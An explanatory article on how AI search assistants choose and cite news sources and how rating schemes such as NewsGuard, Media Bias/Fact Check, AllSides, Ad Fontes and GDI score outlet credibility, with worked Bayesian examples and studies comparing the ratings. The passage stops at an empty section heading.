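# How AI assistants can judge the credibility of news sources without adopting partisan ratings

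## Why an assistant has to judge its sources, and where ratings can enter

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer many questions by searching the web, reading some of the results and writing a reply with links. The pages often disagree, so the assistant has to give some more weight than others. Several organisations rate news outlets for credibility, and an assistant could adopt one set of ratings, though critics argue that some favour one political side. Language models also develop preferences for certain sources during training. The problem is how an assistant can judge reliability without adopting partisan judgments from either the ratings or its training.

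Relatively few people use chatbots for news so far. In a 2025 survey described in Pew Research Center's *New AI chatbot compiles news only from sources rated as reliable*, 2% of US adults said they often got news this way and 7% sometimes did. Among people who got news from chatbots, only 24% found it easy to tell what was true.

### One question, from search to citation

On June 15, 2026, the Kyiv Pechersk Lavra, a historic monastery in Ukraine's capital, caught fire during a Russian air attack. A user might ask an assistant whose weapon hit it. AP's *Russia unleashes a barrage on Ukraine* (2026) attributed the damage to a Russian attack with more than 600 drones and 70 missiles. A day later, the Russian state outlet Sputnik published *Ukraine Not Interested in Truth About Kiev-Pechersk Monastery Incident* (2026), which quoted an analyst who blamed a malfunctioning Patriot interceptor, a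 US-made air defence missile. The analyst also said Ukrainian authorities had switched off surveillance cameras to hide the evidence.

A model trained before June 2026 has no information about the strike, but its training data very likely included a lot of text by and about both AP and Sputnik. That text may incline the model towards one of them before the user types anything.

The assistant first decides whether to search at all. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the model searches when a question concerns recent events, such as a strike, or other facts that may have changed, and answers from memory when the facts are established.

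The assistant then writes its own queries. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after reviewing the first results. Google's version, which its guide for website owners calls "query fan-out," has the model generate several related searches at once. The wording of these queries matters when the facts are in dispute. A query containing "Patriot" will probably return more pages that carry the Russian account than one containing "drone wreckage."

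Ranking puts the results in order. OpenAI attributes ChatGPT's order to "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information" and does not list the factors. Google reuses the ranking systems of its ordinary search engine, which its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes as designed to surface "reliable and relevant information". So these products already include some judgement of reliability, whether or not the company has licensed a rating. Business agreements also matter because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, the feature at launch drew partly on content that partner publishers supplied directly.

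The next step is selecting passages. In the basic version of Claude's search tool, every result goes into the text that the model reads before it answers. According to Anthropic, in newer versions Claude first writes and runs code that filters the results to keep only what is relevant. This filtering could remove Sputnik's page or AP's without the user knowing.

Finally, the assistant writes its answer and attaches citations, which give an incomplete picture of what it read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), an audit of about 14,000 real interactions, found that Perplexity, an AI search service, visited around a dozen relevant websites per question and credited only a few. Gemini gave no citations in 92% of its responses. Models answering the same question added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each extra page they visited, a difference the audit attributes to design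 choices. The products have changed since 2025, but a reader who checks only the links may still miss pages that shaped the answer.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The researchers asked six chatbots with web access a loaded version of the question, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", and all six rejected the premise. Across 30 questions built on Russian, Chinese and Iranian false narratives, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time on average.

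### Credibility and political lean

Source credibility is how much a source deserves to be believed, given its record and practices. Political lean is an outlet's position on the left-right scale. Researchers measure lean from the outlet's content or from the politics of its audience.

The Daily Wire is a US outlet co-founded by the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 12% of Republicans and people who lean Republican said they regularly got news there, compared with 2% on the Democratic side. Trust followed the same pattern, at 14% and 3%. These figures show that the outlet's audience leans right, but they don't measure how often its stories are false. Two outlets with the same audience, whether on the right or the left, could differ greatly in credibility if one corrected its errors within a day and the other left invented quotations online for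 years.

Rating companies say they respect this distinction. NewsGuard says its chatbot accepts both conservative and liberal publishers "with strong convictions", unless those convictions lead them to repeatedly promote provably false claims. People disagree about whether its scores follow this rule.

### Why a source's record is evidence

A report is evidence for a claim to the extent that the outlet would be more likely to publish it if the claim were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says how to use it:

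odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

If a surprising claim has a 5% chance of being true before anyone reports it, its odds are 1 to 19. Outlet A would report such a claim 60% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false, so its likelihood ratio is 30. A's report therefore raises the odds to 30 to 19, a probability of about 61%. Outlet B would also report the claim 60% of the time if it were true, but 20% of the time if it were false. Its likelihood ratio is 3, so its report raises the odds to only 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%.

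Both outlets report the same share of true stories and differ only in how often they publish false ones. To estimate that, an assistant needs to know something about each outlet's past. The record matters less when the claim is ordinary. If the claim starts at a 50% probability, A's report raises it to about 97% and B's raises it to 75%, so the claim is fairly likely even when the report comes from the weaker outlet.

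The ratio also depends on what the claim is and whom it helps. Reuters' *Russia says it did not strike Kyiv monastery* (2026) reported on the day of the fire that Moscow blamed a Patriot missile. A Russian state outlet would very probably repeat that account whether or not it was true. If the chance is 90% either way, the ratio is 1 and the outlet's report should not change anyone's view. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, belongs to the other party to the war, so its claim that Russia was responsible would also count for little on its own. The SSU's statement deserves more weight because it describes physical evidence: fragments of the fuselage and engine of a Geran-2, a Russian attack drone, at the point of impact.

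Domestic partisan outlets raise the same issue. Suppose outlet B's figures of 60% and 20% apply to scandals in the party it opposes. For scandals in its own party, it might publish 30% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, a ratio of 30, which is as good as outlet A's. A single score for the whole outlet does not show the difference between the two ratios. All these percentages are invented, and nobody has measured such ratios for thousands of outlets. A credibility rating is at best a rough substitute for them, and a score of 60 out of 100 does not convert into any particular ratio.

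### Why ten copies are not ten pieces of evidence

Likelihood ratios multiply when reports are independent. If three outlets like B each investigated the 5% claim separately, their combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, raising the claim's probability to about 59%, nearly as far as one report from outlet A would. Ten such outlets would give a ratio of 59,049, making the claim nearly certain. But if nine of the ten reprinted the first report without checking it, they would have done so whether the claim was true or false, so each copy has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 14%. Real cases often fall in between, since an outlet that checks a story before reprinting it adds a little evidence.

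An assistant that searches for the monastery strike will find many such copies. *SBU Says Russian Geran-2 Drone Damaged Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra During Massive Strike* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026), in the Kyiv Post, reported a wreckage analysis by Ukraine's security service, the SBU. *RF spreads fake about "Patriot missile" that allegedly damaged the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra*, from the Ukrainian agency UNN, relayed a strategic communications centre's statement that pointed to the SBU's images, so all three accounts trace back to the SBU. *Russia strikes leave historic Kyiv cathedral in flames* (Vaid, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, credits AFP, AP, Reuters and DPA alongside DW's own writer, so an assistant that finds DW, AP and Reuters in agreement may be counting some of the same reporting twice. On the Russian side, Sputnik's analyst made the same claim that the Russian government had made the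 day before.

The video that the monastery released is separate evidence, because it could have contradicted the wreckage analysis but did not. *Российский удар по Лавре* (Позняковская, 2026), a Russian-language report for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, describes the video as showing a drone hitting the cathedral.

Propagandists can exploit a system that counts the pages supporting a claim. NewsGuard reports that one Russian influence operation published 6.3 million articles in 2025 to spread 207 false claims, or about 30,000 per claim. Models are known to give repeated claims too much weight, so this volume is a practical problem as well as a logical one.

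### Where an outside rating can enter

A developer, a user or an auditor can bring an outside rating into the process at six points. The table shows what happens to Sputnik's page at each point, assuming the rating scheme gives Sputnik a low score.

| Where the rating enters | What happens to Sputnik's page | What changes in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns to give text from such outlets less weight | A general tilt, with no visible trace |
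| Retrieval filter | The page never reaches the model | No quotation from Sputnik and no link, even to refute it |
| Ranking weight | The page falls below others | Sputnik appears mainly when little else matches the query |
| Written instruction | The model reads the page and discounts it | Wording such as "Russian state media claim" |
| Label shown to the user | Nothing | The text stays the same, with a score beside the link |
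| Yardstick in an evaluation | Nothing at the time | Later versions may change if the developer acts on the result |

NewsGuard has sold or built products for several of these points. In February 2023, it offered to license its site scores and its catalogue of false claims to AI developers for training (NewsGuard, 2023). It proposed using them in supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with the desired output. NewsGuard's *Safeguarding Generative AI Models from Spreading Misinformation with Transparently Sourced Data* describes the purpose as fine-tuning models to treat content from trustworthy sites differently. Ratings used in training are the hardest to detect and remove, and they affect answers even when the assistant doesn't search.

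A retrieval filter is much easier to inspect because it is a list. Anthropic gives developers who use Claude's search tool the option of supplying a list of either permitted or blocked domains. ChatGPT search is open by default: "Any public website can appear in ChatGPT search", according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* page.

In June 2026 NewsGuard (2026) launched a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, that draws only on about 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources its journalists have rated. The company excludes sources that promote provably false claims, are run by a hostile foreign state, or score below 60 out of 100 on its nine criteria. The marketing partners at launch included The Atlantic and the libertarian magazine Reason. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* that the service had reached France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the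 UK by September.

On the monastery question, the user would probably lose little from such a filter. Sputnik's page would be missing, but an approved outlet could still report Moscow's denial, as Reuters did. The user loses more when the only good source is obscure. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR of cases in which the only debunking of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found it. NewsGuard operates in nine countries, and Turkey is not one of them, so a list like its own might well lack that page. An outlet just under the threshold also loses income as well as readers, because NewsGuard promises to split revenue equally with the publishers its chatbot cites.

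A ranking weight is gentler than a filter, but if hardly any reliable outlet has covered a story, low-scoring pages rise to the top anyway. This is also when the weight is most needed. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

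Written instructions leave more to the model. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asks for "evidence-based information from reliable sources", a passage the company pointed out to NPR. Unless a developer adds a list or a test, the model has to work out which sources are reliable, and it can fall back on its own source preferences. It can still judge well, and it can trace a claim to its origin, which an outlet's credibility score cannot do. When researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, with no publicly audited data behind them.

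Rating labels reach the user after the assistant has written its answer. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses". The labels come from NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month and adds a score beside each source the chatbot cites. OpenAI and Google do not supply them, and people without the extension do not see them. In NewsGuard's example, ChatGPT had cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, on Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension displayed a score of 15 out of 100. The label did not change ChatGPT's text. The extension also cannot flag a page that the assistant read but did not cite.

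An auditor can use a rating or a list of outlets to grade an assistant's choice of sources. NPR matched the links in chatbot answers against several databases of state-controlled and state-aligned media. A study covered in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) also graded source selection and found state-controlled sources in 35% of answers to foreign policy questions. Such tests can change what users see. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating AI summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses, but objected that the queries were rare and unrepresentative of normal use.

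That gives whoever sets the standard some influence over the answers, even without a licence agreement. NewsGuard is in an unusual position because it audits the leading chatbots and also has its own. It put the leading chatbots' rate of false claims on controversial news topics at 35% in the same announcement that introduced its chatbot as the remedy.

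## How the main rating schemes reach their verdicts

NewsGuard and other organisations that rate news outlets measure different things. Some count the false claims an outlet has presented as fact. Some check editorial practices, such as whether an outlet corrects its errors and names its owner. Others judge how loaded the language is and which side the coverage favours. Most combine these measures in different proportions.

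An assistant deciding whether to believe a report mostly needs to know how often the outlet publishes false claims, because the report's likelihood ratio depends on that rate. Editorial practices are indirect evidence of it. An outlet that publishes corrections probably takes more care than one that doesn't, but a site can name its owner, its editor and all its writers and still make things up. Slant matters mainly for claims that help or hurt the side the outlet favours.

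### Nine pass-or-fail tests

NewsGuard employs about 50 journalists, who rate whole sites, not single articles. An analyst checks the site against nine criteria, and the site receives either all of the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists these weights, as of April 2026:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
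| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

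NewsGuard calls a site with 75 to 99 points "Generally Credible", one with 60 to 74 "Credible with Exceptions", and anything below 60 unreliable. Until the change announced in its *Note to Users*, NewsGuard marked sites green if they scored 60 or more and red if they scored less. It now displays the score, but 60 is still the closest thing to a pass mark and is also the cut-off for the company's chatbot.

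An outlet that fails only the criterion on separating news from opinion loses 12.5 points and scores 87.5, as does one that fails only the corrections criterion. The total doesn't show which fault the outlet has. Failing to correct errors is probably worse for an assistant's purposes, because the errors stay online where the assistant can find them.

The pass-or-fail rule also hides differences of degree. A site can pass on corrections if it regularly publishes at least one a year, so an outlet that fixes one error and ignores fifty minor ones may get the same 12.5 points as an outlet that fixes them all. A site can fail on news and opinion if its news "frequently contains opinionated language", and a site slightly over that line loses as many points as one where every news story is a polemic. NewsGuard concedes that the rule can make scores less precise, but argues that partial credit isn't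 feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites.

NewsGuard's old colour ratings gave even less detail. In 2019 Fox News had a green mark despite failing three of the nine criteria, according to News Literacy Matters' *What Is NewsGuard and How Does It Work* (2019). The New York Times had the same mark, although it then passed all nine.

Adding the points together can also produce odd rankings. Failing the 22-point test on false content is one of the listed reasons for failing the 18-point test on responsible reporting. A site that fails both but passes everything else scores 60, "Credible with Exceptions". Another site that has never published a falsehood would lose 50 points if it disclosed nothing about its owner, editor or writers, didn't label its advertising, mixed news with opinion and had never issued a correction. NewsGuard would call that site unreliable.

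Few real sites are likely to match either description, because a site that publishes many falsehoods will usually leave some uncorrected and lose another 12.5 points. But an assistant that reads only the total could rank two such sites in the wrong order. A developer could avoid this by using the results for each criterion, which NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* lists in its data for each publisher.

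### Counting failed fact checks

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a small US organisation that has rated more than 11,000 sources. Its founder, Dave Van Zandt, works with a few researchers, contractors and volunteers. Under Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, a reviewer reads at least ten headlines and five full stories, looks up the outlet's fact-check record, and gives four marks from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). The factual score is a weighted average:

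factual score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

In MBFC's own example, an outlet with marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6 scores 5.45, which MBFC labels "Mixed". The first mark is mainly the number of uncorrected failures over the past five years, capped at ten. This comes closer to measuring falsehoods than a pass-or-fail test does, but it doesn't adjust for how much an outlet publishes or how often fact-checkers examine it. Three failures in 500 articles are much worse than three in 500,000. The weights also limit the count's effect on the final score. An outlet with ten failures and perfect marks elsewhere would score 4.0, or "Mostly Factual", unless MBFC separately classed it as a questionable source.

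MBFC also publishes a credibility rating, and this one includes political lean. An outlet can earn up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for lean, up to 2 for traffic and 1 for having existed for ten years. Outlets in the "Least Biased" category get all 3 lean points, while those rated Left or Right get 1.

Two small, new outlets with the same "High" factual rating can get different credibility ratings. One in the political centre scores 3 + 3 = 6 points, which means high credibility, while one on the left or right scores 3 + 1 = 4, which means medium credibility. A large, long-established centrist outlet with only a "Mixed" factual rating scores 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, which also means high credibility. A developer who wants to keep credibility separate from lean should therefore use MBFC's factual rating rather than its credibility rating, although one-sidedness still counts for a tenth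 of the factual score.

### Panels of mixed politics

Two US companies, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, try to limit the effect of raters' own politics by putting people from the left, centre and right on each panel.

AllSides rates only political lean. "We don't rate accuracy or credibility", it says on its chart page. The company argues that no news team can reliably tell truth from falsehood on every subject. As an example, it notes that Facebook removed posts about the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, then later reversed the policy. This is a fair warning against marking outlets down for claims that are still in dispute, but a weaker reason for not rating accuracy at all, since in the article making this argument AllSides also identifies stories in The New York Times and the New York Post as plainly false. An assistant cannot use an AllSides rating of "Center" to judge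 how often an outlet is wrong.

For a full editorial review at AllSides, six to nine panellists read the outlet's work separately and then meet to discuss it, and some change their minds. Each then rates the outlet from −6 (farthest left) to +6 (farthest right). AllSides averages the ratings within each of three political groups and then averages the three results, so that extra panellists from one side don't tilt the outcome. The panel can override this average if everyone present agrees on another number.

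AllSides deliberately uses no scoring rubric. If a rubric gave a neutral photo 0 for bias and a sensational headline 8, the average would be 4, although the headline would probably dominate a reader's impression. Without a rubric, however, an outsider can't retrace how a panellist got from the articles to a number.

AllSides also runs blind surveys, in which ordinary Americans rate articles without seeing the branding. In August and September 2025, 543 people took part in one, according to AllSides (2025).

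Ad Fontes Media rates reliability and lean, starting with individual articles and episodes. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. At least three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, score an article from 0 to 64 for reliability and from −42 to +42 for lean. If their scores fall within eight points of each other, the company averages them. Otherwise the analysts discuss the article and may revise their scores, and if they still disagree, a second panel takes over. Ad Fontes classifies analysts as left, centre or right based on how they describe themselves, their positions on 23 topics, and how their colleagues describe them.

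The reliability scale partly measures genre. Fact reporting normally scores 48 to 64, analysis 32 to 48 and opinion 24 to 32. Content below 24 usually has a problem such as an important omission, and content below 16 has been judged misleading or false by the analysts. An opinion column with no factual errors will therefore usually score lower than a routine news report. That is reasonable if the aim is to reward original reporting, but a low average can come from publishing a lot of opinion as well as from errors.

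Ad Fontes gives extra weight to an outlet's worst articles when it scores the outlet. If 14 articles score 45 and one scores 10, the plain average is 42.7, but the published score would be lower. Outsiders can't calculate how much lower because the company keeps the formula secret. Giving the worst articles extra weight makes sense for an assistant too, since an outlet that occasionally fabricates stories is dangerous even if most of its output is sound.

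An average can also hide a wide spread. In an Ad Fontes example published by Poynter (2023), some episodes of the podcast The Joe Rogan Experience leaned strongly left and others strongly right, so the average put the podcast near the centre.

Mixed panels make it harder for one side's raters to mark down the other side's outlets, but they can't remove a mistake that all the panellists share. Discussion also makes the scores less independent. Ad Fontes reports a standard deviation of about three points between its analysts' scores, and part of that agreement may come from analysts persuading each other. In December 2025 AllSides began using a version of its editorial review in which six reviewers score the same articles separately, without discussion.

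### Estimating risk from tone and policies

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit, tried to estimate the risk that a site would mislead its readers, without checking whether particular stories were false. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin assessed 69 US news sites for GDI's *Disinformation Risk Assessment* (2022).

Each site's content score was based on 20 articles, half from its most shared articles on Facebook and half on topics likely to attract disinformation. Three analysts rated the text of each article with the names of the outlet and author removed. For the operational score, reviewers answered 72 questions about the site's ownership, funding and published policies, and seven about known breaches of its own rules. The two scores counted equally towards the final score.

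Five of GDI's ten content indicators concern bias, hostile language or sensationalism. Each of the five has a weight of 1, and all ten weights add up to 7, so these five make up 71% of the content half and about 36% of the whole score. They cover more than tone, because GDI's definition of a biased article includes one that misrepresents facts. GDI wrote that the index did not assess partisanship, but one component, which makes up about 2% of the total by the published formula, rated how closely a site was likely to stick to an ideology.

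GDI's rating of the libertarian magazine Reason shows the effect of the operational half. GDI found that Reason's articles largely avoided unfair targeting but were often biased and sensational. It rated the site "high risk" mainly because Reason scored zero on three operational indicators, having published no information on how it attributes authorship, how it checks and corrects articles, or how it keeps disinformation out of its comments section. To pass NewsGuard's test on corrections, a site must have published corrections, but it doesn't need a written policy. Published corrections are better evidence for an assistant, because anyone can write a policy.

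GDI also set its risk levels relative to the average score of the 69 sites. A site was rated high risk if it scored more than half a standard deviation below that average, and maximum risk if it scored at least one and a half standard deviations below. If every outlet improved by ten points, all the labels would stay the same. Hiding the outlet's name was a strength of the method, although GDI could do this only for the article text.

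AllSides, which rates GDI itself as left-leaning, objected that the method confusingly mixes bias with information quality. The formula supports that objection, whatever one thinks of the resulting list. The Global Disinformation Index's *Report September 2025* (2025) still described GDI as a provider of site ratings. Its *About Us* page now describes research into how harmful content makes money, so the 2022 scores are best treated as historical.

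### Open argument and voluntary audit

Volunteer editors of the English-language Wikipedia keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have discussed repeatedly. They argue about a source on an open noticeboard, citing its errors, its corrections and how other reliable publications treat it. In formal cases, an uninvolved editor sums up the result, weighing the arguments instead of counting votes. The main verdicts are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", which means that editors should normally not cite the source at all.

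Wikipedia's list uses no points or weights. It can give one outlet different verdicts for different subjects, which a single score cannot do. For Fox News, it treats politics and science separately from other coverage. Wikipedia's rules also allow a reliable source to be biased. The weakness is that the outcome depends partly on who joins the discussion. An outlet's absence from the list usually means only that editors have not argued about it often enough.

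The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), started by the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders, examines an outlet's processes rather than its stories. A participating outlet answers a standard set of questions about its ownership, funding, editorial rules, corrections and complaints, and publishes the answers. It can then hire an independent auditor to check them and award a certificate. The certificate shows that the outlet has the processes it describes, but not that its stories are true. Because taking part is voluntary, a missing certificate is weak evidence against an outlet.

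### What each scheme counts

| Scheme | Published falsehoods | Editorial practices | Tone or slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Yes: 22 points directly, and part of other criteria | Yes: most of the remaining points | In part: undisclosed one-sidedness, opinion in news, sensational headlines |
| Ad Fontes Media | Yes: part of the reliability score | Not directly | Yes: a separate lean score |
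| Media Bias/Fact Check | Yes: 40% of the factual score | Yes: 50% of the factual score | Yes: 10% of the factual score, and up to 3 credibility points |
| AllSides | No | Only as signs of lean | Yes: the whole rating |
| Global Disinformation Index | Not directly | Yes: about half of the score | Yes: about 36% of the score |
| Wikipedia's list | Yes, as evidence in discussion | Yes, as evidence in discussion | Not a sufficient reason for a low rating |
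| JTI | No | Yes: the whole assessment | No |

AllSides could call an outlet centrist and JTI could certify its processes without anyone having checked its stories. Because the schemes assess different things, a developer who averaged all seven verdicts would get a result with no clear meaning.

### Where the rater's judgement enters

Raters have to choose which of an outlet's articles to read. MBFC requires at least five full stories and Ad Fontes at least 15 articles, while GDI used 20. Suppose 5% of an outlet's articles are misleading. A random sample of five would contain no misleading articles 77% of the time, compared with 46% for a sample of 15 and 36% for a sample of 20. Otero and colleagues consider an outlet highly unreliable if even 5% of its content is inaccurate or fabricated, so a minimum sample could easily fail to reveal such an outlet. Ad Fontes adds articles when scores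 vary widely, but this helps only if the first sample contains a misleading article.

Ad Fontes picks prominent articles, reasoning that publishers often feature opinionated content to attract readers. GDI took half of its sample from topics where it expected disinformation. Both methods probably catch more problems than a random sample would, but they add another judgement, about what to sample. If a rater chooses mainly topics that one side tends to get wrong, that side's outlets will look worse than they would with different topics.

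Raters also have to interpret the criteria. NewsGuard defines content as "egregiously misleading" if it would give an average reader "a significantly distorted view of the facts". If an article correctly reports a vaccine's side effect but leaves out how rare it is, one analyst might see a serious distortion and another an incomplete story. The analyst must also decide whether such articles are common enough, and the topics important enough, to put readers at risk. If so, an otherwise perfect site falls from 100 to 78, or to 60 if it also fails the responsible-reporting test. Senior editors and both chief executives review each rating, which should catch careless decisions but may miss an assumption they all share.

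MBFC's reviewers can count misinformation they have documented themselves, as well as cases found by fact-checkers. Van Zandt then has the final say on every rating. *About Media Bias / Fact Check* presents this as a way to keep the ratings consistent, and it may well do so, but any blind spot he has could affect all 11,000 ratings.

Measuring lean requires deciding where the centre is. Ad Fontes defines its US categories by the positions of current elected officials, so an outlet's score can change when the parties' positions change. MBFC bases 70% of its lean score on the economic and social positions an outlet promotes.

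In AllSides' first review without discussion, the reviewers moved The Bulwark, a site founded by conservative critics of Donald Trump, from "Lean Right" to "Left", with a score of −3.57. All six reviewers, including the two from the right, placed it on the left. AllSides (2026) lists several articles that led to this result, all critical of Trump or his administration. The outlet may have changed, or opposition to Trump may now count as left-leaning regardless of a writer's other views. Either way, the new rating is not evidence that The Bulwark has become more or less accurate.

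The weights are judgements too. NewsGuard sets its weights by importance, and Otero and colleagues call the numbers on their scales "somewhat arbitrary". Neither claims to have derived the numbers from data on how often outlets with a given fault publish false claims.

### Who pays, and how an outlet can object

| Scheme | Who pays | How an outlet can object | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
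| NewsGuard | Technology, AI and advertising companies; subscribers | Comment before publication, file a complaint, ask for a new review | Criteria and weights; subscribers also see scores and reports |
| Ad Fontes Media | Buyers of its data | No formal appeal in its methodology; it invites suggestions by email | Method and chart, but not the weighting formula |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | Advertisers, members, donors and data licensees | Submit evidence; the founder decides | Method and a report on each source |
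| AllSides | Commercial users of its data, among others | Send feedback, which can trigger a review | Ratings, methods used and level of confidence |
| Global Disinformation Index | Formerly the UK government, among others | No appeal route in its 2022 methodology | Method, and the ten best and ten worst US sites |
| Wikipedia's list | Donors to Wikipedia; the raters are unpaid | Open a new discussion | The list and the discussions behind it |
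| JTI | Outlets pay for their own audits; grants support the project | Taking part is voluntary | The outlet's published answers |

NewsGuard takes no money from the publishers it rates, and it contacts a site for comment before publishing a failing mark. It also publishes complaints and links to them from its report on the site. Publishers get stronger rights this way than most of the other companies offer, although NewsGuard still judges its own ratings. The company says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts.

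Some of those improvements may be weak evidence of accuracy. A site that starts naming its owner, editor and writers can gain 17.5 points without changing how it reports or checks stories. That could raise its score from 47.5 to 65, past the threshold that NewsGuard's chatbot uses.

A scheme's customers may also influence what it measures. GDI designed its ratings for advertisers, who have reason to avoid angry or sensational pages even when every statement on them is true. Ad Fontes also sells scores to advertisers. Tone is a sensible thing to measure when placing advertisements, but an assistant needs to judge whether an article is accurate, and it can be true or false whatever its tone.

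## How closely the schemes agree

Although the schemes measure different things, their ratings mostly agree across thousands of sites. They disagree much more about the well-known partisan outlets that people argue over. Agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, since raters may copy one another or share a mistaken assumption.

### Six sets of ratings, one combined score

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings from 2022 or earlier, each rescaled to run from 0 (lowest quality) to 1 (highest).

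| Rating set | Sites | Where the ratings come from |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 | Nine weighted criteria |
| Lasser list | 4,767 | A merger of lists by media and fact-checking organisations |
| Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) | 3,216 | Scores for accuracy and for lack of bias |
| Iffy index | 1,388 | Sites to which MBFC gives low credibility |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 | Scores for reliability and for lack of bias |
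| Fact-checkers | 60 | Eight professionals' trust in each site |

Lin and colleagues first measured agreement with ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which show how close two sets of scores come to a straight line when plotted against each other. These ranged from 0.32 to 0.86 between pairs of rating sets. Because the scores don't follow a bell curve, the researchers also reported rank correlations, which compare each outlet's place when the outlets are listed from best to worst under each scheme. A rank correlation is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if one list reverses the other, and 0 if an outlet's place on one list doesn't help predict its place on the other. The rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, so every pair agreed to some extent and some agreed very closely.

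A rank correlation compares only the order, so two schemes can rank outlets alike and still fail very different numbers of them. With a pass mark of 0.60, 80% of the fact-checkers' sites would fail, compared with 29% of Ad Fontes's. The choice of sites explains part of this gap, because 40 of the fact-checkers' 60 sites were hyperpartisan or published fake news.

To build one score for every site, Lin and colleagues first had to fill in the missing ratings. Their software started with guesses. Then, for each rating set in turn, it used the sites with real scores to estimate how that set related to the others, and predicted the missing scores from that. It repeated this for several rounds. About 98% of the Ad Fontes scores and more than 99% of the fact-checkers' scores in the completed data are estimates. The researchers produced several completed versions and kept the one with the highest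 average correlation between rating sets, which favours agreement. The correlations of 0.32 to 0.90 come from the original ratings, so this choice does not affect them.

Principal component analysis then turned the columns of scores into one:

combined score = (weight 1 × column 1) + (weight 2 × column 2) + …

The method chooses the weights that spread the outlets out as much as possible, so columns that rise and fall together have the most influence on the result. This single score captured 68.21% of the variation in the data. The final list covers 11,520 domains, with Reuters at 1.00, The New York Times at 0.86 and Natural News at 0.00. The public version leaves out NewsGuard's scores because NewsGuard does not allow others to publish aggregates that include them. Lin and colleagues report very similar results when those scores are included.

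The combined score partly measures lack of political bias as well as credibility. It draws on 16 columns, with some sources supplying several, and six of them reward an outlet for lacking political bias, either alone or together with accuracy. An accurate but partisan outlet can therefore lose points. Some columns are also averages of others, which guarantees part of the 68%. These details matter because researchers now use the combined score to grade language models.

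### NewsGuard and GDI on the same 31 outlets

Pratelli and Petrocchi (2022), in *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability*, compared NewsGuard with the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) criterion by criterion. They had helped carry out GDI's study of Italian news sites and held a NewsGuard licence, so they could see both sets of results for 31 outlets. They counted an outlet as passing if it scored at least 60 from NewsGuard or 50 from GDI.

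NewsGuard and GDI agreed on 24 of the 31 outlets, or 77%, passing 20 and failing four. The other seven all passed NewsGuard but failed GDI.

Two schemes that pass most outlets will often agree by chance, which at these pass rates would produce about 61% agreement. Corrected for chance, their agreement scores about 0.4, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is well below 0.67, which *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) cites as the minimum even for tentative conclusions. The paper reports scores of only 0.19 and 0.42 between pairs of companies that judge whether articles are safe to advertise on.

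Pratelli and Petrocchi then matched each NewsGuard criterion with its nearest GDI equivalents and counted the outlets on which the results agreed:

| NewsGuard criterion | Outlets with the same result from GDI |
|---|---|
| Separating news from opinion | 100% |
| Avoiding deceptive headlines | 97% |
| Gathering and presenting information responsibly | 94% |
| Naming content creators | 84% |
| Not publishing false content | 71% |
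| Correcting errors | 52% |
| Disclosing ownership and financing | 32% |
| Labelling advertising | 23% |
| Revealing who is in charge | 16% |

The schemes agreed about how the articles were written but disagreed about the organisations behind them. GDI was stricter about the organisations, which fits the fact that it gives points for published policies. The 71% figure for false content is hard to interpret because GDI has no direct equivalent of NewsGuard's test. The two sets of raters also read different articles at different times, and GDI's raters in Italy were computer scientists, while NewsGuard's were journalists.

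### How a high correlation can hide sharp disagreement

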